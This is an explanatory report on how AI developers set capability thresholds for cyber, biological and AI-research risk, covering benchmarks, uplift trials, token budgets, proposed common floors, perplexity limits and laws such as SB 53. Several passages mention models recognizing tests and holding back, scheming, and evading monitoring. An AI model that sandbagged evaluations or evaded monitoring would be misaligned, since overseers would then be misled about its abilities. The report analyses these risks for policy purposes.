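A saturated benchmark can't rank models, but it can sometimes still serve as a threshold. If completing TLO marked the point of danger, it wouldn't matter that every new model completed it, because every new model would need safeguards. Saturation is a problem when models reach the top of a test without being dangerous, because there is no higher score to use as the threshold instead. That is probably what happened with the long-form biothreat questions.

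A benchmark can meet all three requirements without indicating where the trigger should be. To work that out, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a model that can do every task in a benchmark up to a certain difficulty, and estimate how likely a particular step of an attack is to succeed with its help. Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a curve that converts scores into risk estimates.

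The experts' answers are informed guesses. As a check, the researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three. But the check involved only one person, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, which have a track record.

The method suits TLO better than VCT because it works best with realistic tasks that testers can rank by difficulty. Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks made up of many small items, such as multiple-choice questions. An expert would struggle to say what a score of 50% on hundreds of such questions implies for an attack. VCT scores are therefore hard to convert into risk by this method, even though VCT does fairly well on the three requirements.

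Even a good curve doesn't determine the score at which a developer should act. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) describes three quantities: how much risk a developer will tolerate, the score at which it acts, and how well its safeguards must work at that point. Choosing any two determines the third. Developers have mostly not stated how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

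### A threshold needs a computing budget

The score also depends on elicitation. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the token budget on TLO from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. A model that completed an average of 11 steps with the smaller budget could complete about 17 with the larger one. If the trigger were half of the 32 steps, that model would cross it only with the larger budget. A trigger is undefined unless it specifies a token budget, and in practice whoever runs the test decides whether the model has crossed it by choosing the budget.

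When McFadyen and colleagues stopped their TLO runs at 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't complete the rest of the attack, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. On a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. Even with these very large budgets, the tests established only a lower bound on ability for most of the models.

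Someone also has to choose the budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results on small budgets indicate what poorly funded attackers could do, while results on large budgets indicate what well-funded ones could do. Choosing a budget is partly choosing which attackers to worry about. That choice would need regular revision, because the price of a successful run can fall quickly. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy at a price that almost any criminal could afford.

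Feedback during the test also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, letting models resubmit their answers raised scores by 25 points if the testers told them whether each answer was right, and by only 9 points if they didn't. Feedback is realistic in a cyber test, since a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, but someone doing laboratory work may have to wait days or weeks.

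A trigger such as "50% on CyberGym" is ambiguous unless it also specifies the tasks and test setup. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce real software flaws. Anterola and colleagues give a top score of about 20% on its full set of 1,507 tasks, but OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own test setup.

A generous budget doesn't help if a model recognizes that it is being tested and holds back, which Anthropic acknowledges is possible. This failure is especially bad because the low score reassures the testers.

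### Why biology is harder

A cyber range can contain a whole attack, but nobody can safely build the biological equivalent, so biological tests cover only parts of a project. An attacker would need a workable plan, materials, laboratory skill and a way to use the result, and would fail if any one were missing. Benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, which matters most at the planning stage. Anterola and colleagues found no agreed way to test AI on the last stages.

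The chance that the whole project succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage. The table uses invented figures for a novice who faces a planning stage and three practical ones.

| What the model improves | Chance of success at planning | Chance at each practical stage | Chance for the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Planning only | 90% | 10% | About 1 in 1,100 |
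| Practical stages only | 20% | 30% | About 1 in 185 |
| Everything | 90% | 30% | About 1 in 41 |

A benchmark of planning knowledge would show a huge jump for a model that helped only with planning and no change for one that helped only with the practical stages, even though the second would add about seven times as much risk.

Help with planning still matters in this example because it makes success 4.5 times as likely, though the absolute risk stays below one in a thousand. A developer that acts when a model doubles an attacker's chances would add safeguards, but one that looks at absolute risk might not.

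The practical barriers may also be weaker than a simple calculation suggests. If there are several ways to get through a stage, the chance of getting through it is higher than the chance of succeeding by any one of them. AI tools that guide laboratory work, together with automated equipment, may turn some practical problems into informational ones. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the protection these barriers provide as a "time-limited assumption".

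Researchers have few ways to check such estimates. They can compare cybersecurity figures with records of real breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is practically nothing to compare with. Anterola and colleagues concluded that no biological test could serve the purpose that TLO serves in cybersecurity.

### Trials with people

An uplift trial comes closer to the real question because it measures what people can do with a model's help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a series of these trials, in which experts with PhDs wrote a demanding virology protocol, some with the model and others with only the internet. Anthropic decided in advance that doubling the average score would be an important signal.

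| Model | Average score with the model | Average score without it, implied by the ratio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | About 31% | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | About 27% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | About 34% | 1.97 |

Opus 4.5 would have reached the signal if the people without the model had scored about half a percentage point lower. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the samples were small and Anthropic didn't report confidence intervals. If each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (both figures are invented), the 95% confidence interval for a ratio of 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. Such a trial couldn't distinguish 1.82 from 1.97, or either from 2.

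The ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, which probably explains why the control group, which had no model, did better in the later trial. Anthropic sensibly compared each model with the control group from its own trial. Comparing Opus 4.5 with the earlier control group would have given a ratio of about 2.4, but part of the difference would have come from the extra time. The highest possible ratio also falls as the control group's score rises, so no model can double a score above 50%.

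The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and its users made more critical errors. It may have been less capable at this task, or it may have recognized the trial and held back. The difference could also be noise.

Anthropic's second signal was based on those critical errors. In the Opus 4.5 trial, the marker was an average of fewer than 4.5 errors out of a possible 18, and participants with the model averaged 5.8. By the time Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, the marker was 1.8, so that model's average of 4.3 errors did not meet it but would have met the old one.

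Each error is serious, so there is a good case for the stricter marker, and Anthropic had warned that it might update its figures. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a marker because it learned something or because a new model was about to reach it.

All of these trials graded documents, and Anthropic cautions that a written protocol may be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on the largest and longest randomized trial of whether language models help novices in a physical laboratory. Access to the models didn't increase the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model. However, so few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial could have missed a real effect, and the novices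 with models tended to get further through the protocols.

The trial is fairly direct evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and practical help. Leading models from mid-2025 scored roughly 35% to 41% on VCT, well above the expert average, but didn't clearly help novices finish the work. One possible explanation is that experts write VCT's questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. Another is that the novices needed more training in how to use the models. The trial is weak evidence about the danger today because models have improved a great deal since then.

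A cheaper approach is to have novices take the benchmarks with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study that used eight benchmarks, including VCT. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did written tasks over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical training did longer computing tasks. Such a study can measure how much of a model's knowledge reaches a novice, but not what the novice could then do in a laboratory.

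### Judgment instead of a fixed trigger

With evidence this uneven, a developer might reasonably prefer to weigh it case by case. For example, when Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for automated AI research, the threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic considered a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks enough to rule this out, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

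Anthropic then considered a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. Half said that it had at least doubled their productivity, but none thought that it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The company concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. A fixed trigger would have gone off because of a 0.004 margin on a test of short tasks, and that would probably have been a mistake. But after the model passed Anthropic's own marker, the company relied partly on the opinions of its own staff.

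Anthropic has also had trouble with the wording of its biological thresholds. In April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, it said it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed even the lower threshold. It also acknowledged that, on a literal reading of the upper threshold, many models already gave "significant help" to the people it described. Anthropic argued that this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address.

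Anthropic revised the upper threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the new threshold, though less clearly than earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the old threshold's wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the new version depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon.

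Anthropic's conclusions may still be right. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, agreed that this later model was probably below the upper threshold. It was more critical of how Anthropic had reached its decision, which depended heavily on the subjective judgments of possibly fewer than ten experts. It also suspected poor elicitation in one automated test, where it estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. It found no sign that anyone outside the company had checked the biological and chemical assessment before release.

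The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, were again mixed. Expert teams used the model on demanding research projects, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model hadn't crossed the upper threshold, but asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision.

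Without an answer to that question, outsiders can review the evidence and decide whether the argument is convincing, but they can't audit the decision. An audit checks whether the company did what it promised, which is possible only if the promise was specific enough to break. Even the standard for Anthropic's arguments is partly optional. GovAI notes that the policy includes a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy ultimately rests on trust.

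Stelling and colleagues found the same problem across the industry. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. The median framework earned 18% of the available marks. That score partly reflects the marking scheme, which rewards measurable thresholds set in advance. The scheme follows the approach of Campos and colleagues, and Campos is also one of the graders.

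Developers could give auditors something to check without basing the decision on a score alone. Before each round of tests, a company could publish which results would alarm it and explain any change to those markers before seeing the new model's scores. It could still conclude that an alarming result was misleading, but it would have to say why. Anthropic already sets some markers in advance, so it would mainly need to publish them earlier and explain changes such as the one from 4.5 errors to 1.8.

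### What low and high scores can do

Scores are most informative when they are low. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on a set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio, which cover the kind of unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms. It expected that a model that did badly would be unable to help with inventive weapons work, but said it was unclear what a passing score would be. Opus 4.5 scored 52%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic treated the result as only a weak signal of progress. It also worried that a series of small gains could carry a model past an important threshold unnoticed.

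A high score is better used as a reason for closer study. The Frontier Model Forum recommends treating even the biological threshold mainly as a prompt for further assessment or safeguards, because information alone may not be enough for an attacker to overcome the practical obstacles.

Developers could agree on a common trigger of this kind more easily than on one that restricts a model permanently. For example, a score above an agreed level could trigger an outside examination, with temporary safeguards until the examiners finished. A false alarm would mean some weeks of testing and delay, so developers could set the level low. They would still need to agree on the budget and test conditions, since a model that runs out of tokens or holds back could score below the level and go unexamined.

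The savings would go mostly to developers behind the frontier, whose models might still score low enough to skip the examination. Frontier models have already passed the experts' average on VCT and probably saturated TLO, so nearly every new frontier model would need the expensive trials and expert judgment that benchmarks were supposed to reduce.

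## What common thresholds have been proposed, and how would they be derived?

Few of the proposals for common thresholds include a number that an outsider could apply today. In January 2025, Pistillo suggested a shared list of abilities to watch for. The Frontier Model Forum described the kind of help with biological weapons that should alert a developer. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues derived thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research, but couldn't derive one for biology. The most recent proposal, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), bases limits on how well a model predicts text.

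| Proposal | What it measures | Number named | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of precursor abilities | Component skills that lead to a dangerous ability | None | Safety measures based on a written safety case |
| Forum's biology threshold | Whether a model helps non-experts | None | Closer assessment, then safeguards if needed |
| Cyber floor | Complete attacks on TLO | More than zero, with 100 million tokens per run | Stronger safeguards, not specified |
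| Biology floor | Estimated rise in an attacker's chance of success | Doubling, as an example | Not yet usable |
| AI research floor | Speed of improvement on an index of benchmarks | Five times the trend for three months | Not specified |
| Perplexity limits | How well a model predicts text | None | No further progress until monitoring improves |

### A shared list of precursors

Pistillo calls the proposal "FSPs Plus", after "frontier safety policies", another name for safety frameworks. Developers would all replace their own capability thresholds with the same standard list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it has a dangerous ability. For an attack on a corporate network, these might include finding a flaw, gaining administrator rights and moving from one machine to the next.

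Pistillo wants standards bodies to write it, either international ones such as ISO or national ones such as NIST in the United States. The Frontier Model Forum could start by finding out what developers already agree on. Developers would also write safety cases at set points in a model's development and release. They would choose protections according to how convincing those cases were, and use the cases to revise their frameworks.

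Precursors give early warning. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 would have crossed a threshold set at half of TLO's steps about two months before Mythos Preview finished the attack.

But a list of skills doesn't specify how reliably a model must perform each one, or how many of them make it dangerous. The list would also become outdated. Pistillo notes that OpenAI wrote its first framework when GPT-4 was its latest public model, and that within about a year its newer models showed abilities the framework didn't cover, such as scheming (pursuing hidden goals). A standards body that needs many parties to agree would probably respond more slowly than OpenAI did.

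### Help for non-experts

The Frontier Model Forum sets its biological threshold at "non-expert uplift", meaning help that would let people without specialist training do what they otherwise couldn't. It treats this threshold mainly as a trigger for closer assessment.

This is a sensible place to look for agreement, because Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High threshold already describe much the same person. But Anterola and colleagues warn that the companies agree only on the wording. They would prefer a measured minimum, and the Forum does not specify a score.

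### Deriving the cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as attempts times success rate times damage. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year without help from AI. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, choosing the number of attempts, success rate and damage for each so that the total comes to $500 billion.

They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through an online service. For each kind of attack, they estimate how many extra attempts the model would lead to and how often those would succeed.

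| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware or network takeover, large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
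| Data theft and extortion, large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

The next step is to multiply by a figure for how the model is released. The figure is 1 for public access, 2 for downloadable weights and about 0.6 for a public service with safety filters. If only vetted customers have access, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for state-backed attackers, who can pose as legitimate users. The added harm comes to about $136 billion a year with downloadable weights, $39 billion with filters and $0.3 billion with vetting.

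Finally, Anterola and colleagues compare these results with a reference of $1 billion a year. Dividing 1 by 67.9 gives about 0.015, so safeguards would have to cut exposure to roughly 1.5% of what it would be with public access. This figure is the most useful result of the exercise because an auditor can test whether a company meets it. A company that vets its customers would need evidence that its identity checks, monitoring and protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) together remove 98.5% of the harm.

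The 1.5% figure is much less certain than it looks. Nearly every input is the authors' own estimate, as they say repeatedly, and the $500 billion total has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying only that total across the interval changes the permitted exposure from about 7% to 0.7%.

The 60% success rate against large companies comes from Mythos Preview completing TLO, an undefended simulation, in six of ten runs. That rate is applied without adjustment to real businesses. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% for the same quantity when they multiply the chances of success at each phase of an attack. They report the sevenfold gap as an open question.

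The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, which matters most for phishing and other common attacks, the source of about 73% of the added harm. If defensive AI cancelled half of that harm, the total would fall to $43 billion. The calculation also counts only extra attempts, which could make the total too low. If the 80 million phishing attempts that would happen anyway succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the phishing row would rise from $19.2 billion to $35.2 billion.

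The reference value is also a choice. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion figure from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, but their total adds up millions of small incidents. A $1 billion rise would be 0.2% of that total, and nobody could observe it because the total is uncertain by a factor of several. Tolerating a 1% rise, or $5 billion, would allow exposure of about 7%.

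Anterola and colleagues make their strong claim only about public access, which they estimate would add far more than $1 billion of harm even if cybercrime does only $100 billion of damage a year. That conclusion holds up well within their model, but it doesn't help decide where to set the trigger. They calculate that a model that never completed TLO would still add about $49.9 billion of harm, nearly all of it through phishing, fraud and simpler malware. By the $1 billion standard, companies should have restricted models well before any of them could finish TLO.

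### One complete attack

Anterola and colleagues accept that the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They set it at the first complete TLO attack because no model before 2026 had managed one, which makes it a visible change in what models can do. They also expect "more than zero" to be harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to defend.

The rule requires testers to fix the token budget, test setup and number of runs in advance. Testers would then calculate the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the lowest true success rate reasonably compatible with the results, so that one noisy result doesn't determine the outcome. With the usual 95% interval, a model whose true success rate equaled this bound would do at least as well as the tested model only 2.5% of the time. The trigger fires if the bound is above zero.

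Requiring the bound to be above zero adds nothing to requiring at least one completion. The bound is exactly zero with no completions and above zero with one or more, however many runs there were. With a cut-off above zero, the result would also depend on the number of runs.

| Complete attacks in 10 runs | Lower bound | Fires above 0? | Fires above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.003 | Yes | No |
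| 2 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.26 | Yes | Yes |

Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs, not three. With a cut-off of 0.05, that one-run difference would determine whether OpenAI had to add safeguards. Mythos Preview's six completions would trigger either version.

A single completion proves that a model can finish the attack, provided that it didn't cheat, but not that it can do so often enough to matter. A model that finishes one run in a hundred has about a 10% chance of triggering the "more than zero" rule in ten runs, and a 63% chance in a hundred runs. The rule becomes stricter as testers do more runs, so developers would have a reason to argue for fewer. Anterola and colleagues don't propose a number.

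The 0.05 cut-off has the opposite problem, because in ten-run tests it would catch a model that truly succeeds 20% of the time only about a third of the time. With 40 runs, it would require six completions and catch that model about 84% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on a much harder network cost a median of $168 each, so 40 runs of TLO should be affordable. A cut-off with enough runs looks better than a rule triggered by a single success, though someone would have to justify choosing 0.05.

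TLO is the lowest level in the proposal. Higher levels would cover the discovery of unknown software flaws and complete attacks on well-defended targets. The authors suggest using the full CyberGym set for the first but give no threshold score, and they name no test for the second. They note that TitanCA, a system of AI agents, had already found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. AISI's Zero Energy range, published after their paper, is an obvious candidate for the top level.

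### Why the method gives no number for biology

The formula for expected harm is the same for biological attacks, except that it counts casualties instead of dollars. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that all three inputs are guesses, which experts can refine but nobody can test.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a floor would look like if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate, as a range, how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success at each stage. A computer would draw a random value from each range, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times. The floor would be crossed if the 90th-percentile result exceeded a limit set in advance, such as a doubling of the attacker's chances, meaning that at least one simulation in ten exceeded that limit.

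Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts think a model multiplies the chance of success by 1 to 1.5 when acquiring materials, by 1 to 1.6 when preparing the weapon, and by 1 to 1.4 when delivering it. If every value in each range is equally likely, the average combined increase is 1.95 times, just below the limit, but the 90th percentile is about 2.5 times, which triggers the floor. Wider ranges would raise the 90th percentile further, so a panel that knew less could trigger the floor sooner. This is cautious, but it might also tempt companies to look for confident experts.

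Most of the increase would have to come from those three stages, so that better planning advice, which models already give, couldn't trigger the floor by itself. A model would also need an expert-level VCT score, but leading models already have one.

There is still no set of stage-by-stage estimates that several companies accept. A trial by RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI help, but RAND judged each plan as a whole. Anthropic's trials cover laboratory work, and outsiders can't repeat them. The best stage-by-stage exercise covered cyberattacks. A group led by FAR.AI, a safety research organization, is working on better estimates for biology under the EU's AI Act.

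### AI research at five times the usual speed

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a rate of progress that the three largest companies' own thresholds already imply, instead of estimating harm.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI has a threshold, well above its High level, for a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

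The first two thresholds both amount to one extra year of progress, if "several months" means three, as Anterola and colleagues interpret it. A year at twice the normal speed produces two years' progress, and three months at five times the normal speed produces fifteen months' progress. They propose the faster, shorter version as the floor because a model would need to be more advanced to reach it, so every company should be able to accept it.

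The two versions are equivalent only over those exact periods. If progress ran at twice the normal speed for five years, developers would gain five extra years of progress without setting off a trigger set at five times the normal speed.

The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale and still works when some of them are saturated, as long as others are still hard. A company's rate of progress is its gain in ECI points divided by the time between its models. The paper then compares this rate with an earlier trend.

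The proposed floor, five times the earlier rate of progress, was tested on Mythos Preview using Anthropic's version of the index. The model scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had gained 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor.

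The answer depends heavily on the period used for the trend, and Anterola and colleagues leave that open, suggesting either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and Anterola and colleagues' own trend comes almost entirely from the faster period. If Anthropic's earlier progress had been slower by the same proportion, a trend from before April 2024 would put Mythos Preview at about 5.1 times, just over the floor. This is only a rough illustration, because Epoch AI's figure covers the whole industry and Anthropic's scores come from a different version of the index.

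Holding back a release would also lower a company's measured rate, because the same gain would be spread over a longer period. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

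A doubling is far short of the fivefold increase that the common floor requires, so it would not have triggered the floor. The floor also cannot account for expected progress, which Anthropic relied on five days later when it declared its own threshold met. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is retrospective, since it measures the progress that led to a model rather than the progress that the model will make possible.

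Even for a common floor, this threshold may be too permissive to be useful, because a developer would already have been working at five times the normal speed for three months before crossing it. A lower multiple sustained for longer, such as twice the trend for a year, would at least have a chance of catching the kind of acceleration METR found, and would be much closer to what Anthropic has already accepted for itself.

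### Limits on perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The score at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average score over the whole text is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

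Developers use this measure during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, so developers should track the measure regardless of how much of their research AI does. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for its newest models. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

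Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Later limits would follow. The limits would apply to development itself, even of a model that nobody outside the company could use.

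Pachocki didn't name the first limit. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and the monitoring milestone is an example. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, when critics objected to the details, several people defending the idea replied that it wasn't a specific proposal.

A shared limit would require every developer to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same units, but companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 24. If one company divides the passage into 24 tokens and the other into 32, the first model scores 1.0 per token and the second scores 0.75, which makes the second seem far more advanced. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's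 models much closer to any limit.

Measuring loss per word or per character would fix this. Choosing the text is harder, because loss is lower on predictable text and misleadingly low on text the model saw in training. OpenAI used a fixed internal dataset. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic also measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A common limit would need a secret set of text on which a trusted body could test every developer's models.

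Perplexity measures general ability and isn't a hazard benchmark. It can't show whether a model knows more about viruses or is better at breaking into networks, so a limit on it would restrain useful and dangerous abilities alike. Such a limit is reasonable if the worry is about abilities nobody has thought to test for, which is Pachocki's point. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular model needs a filter on biology questions.

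*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that lower perplexity doesn't even guarantee more correct answers. On a test of ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a 51% chance every time gets all ten right and has a log-perplexity of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a 95% chance on nine questions and 40% on the tenth gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.14, which is much lower and therefore better.

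Equal drops in perplexity may not be equally important. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, 杨 (2026) notes Pachocki's own caveat that text contains some unpredictability no model can remove, and that nobody knows how much. Close to that minimum, a tiny fall in perplexity could mean a large gain in intelligence, so a limit set on perplexity might be closer than it looks.

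Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

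Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

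Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

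### Other responses

Outside researchers mostly welcomed the data but doubted the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. Another METR employee thought it a better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of text the models hadn't seen.

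In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued against limiting finished models because researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. Anyone who stole those methods, or used them after the limit lifted, would make a sudden jump in capability. Stein-Perlman preferred to cap computing power or require a delay between training a model and deploying it, and doubted that anyone could soon produce strong evidence that it was safe to resume. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most measures, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be inadequate.

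Unlike most of the other plans, Pachocki's proposal sets a condition for going past its limit, but companies may not judge that condition impartially. A developer can measure perplexity to two decimal places, but deciding whether a new monitoring method works well enough takes the kind of judgment that companies already exercise privately. A company waiting at the limit would have a strong reason to decide that the method is good enough.

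On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive capability threshold. It suggested perplexity as a way to measure progress. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, read this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI has published measurements and a rough forecast of where the next big change will come. But OpenAI could answer the criticism by naming a first limit for its own models and the evidence it would need before passing it.

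## Who could make developers act on a common threshold?

Several laws and agreements now call for AI developers to have thresholds or controls, but none requires all developers to add safeguards at the same capability level. The US government has a process for setting a common cyber threshold, but the process is classified and participation is voluntary for developers.

| Instrument | Does it set a common threshold? | Does it prescribe tests? | What follows a breach? |
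|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, each developer sets its own | No | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, each developer sets its own | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | No, each developer defines its risk tiers and the risk it will accept | It requires testing but names no benchmark | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
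| US executive order of June 2026 | Yes, for cyber abilities, through a classified process | Yes, also classified | Nothing, because taking part is voluntary |
| Joint Commitment of September 2026 | No | No | No penalty |

### Fines for breaking one's own rules

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that includes its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a company doesn't.

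The law's definition of catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) applies to everyone, but it specifies an amount of harm rather than a level of ability. So each company still decides which abilities create a serious risk of that much harm and which tests would reveal them.

Suppose developers A and B from the earlier example both fail to add safeguards. Both models score 55, but A's trigger is 40 and B's is 70. California can fine A for breaking its promise, but B has kept to its framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely. SB 53 discourages this a little by making companies publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks.

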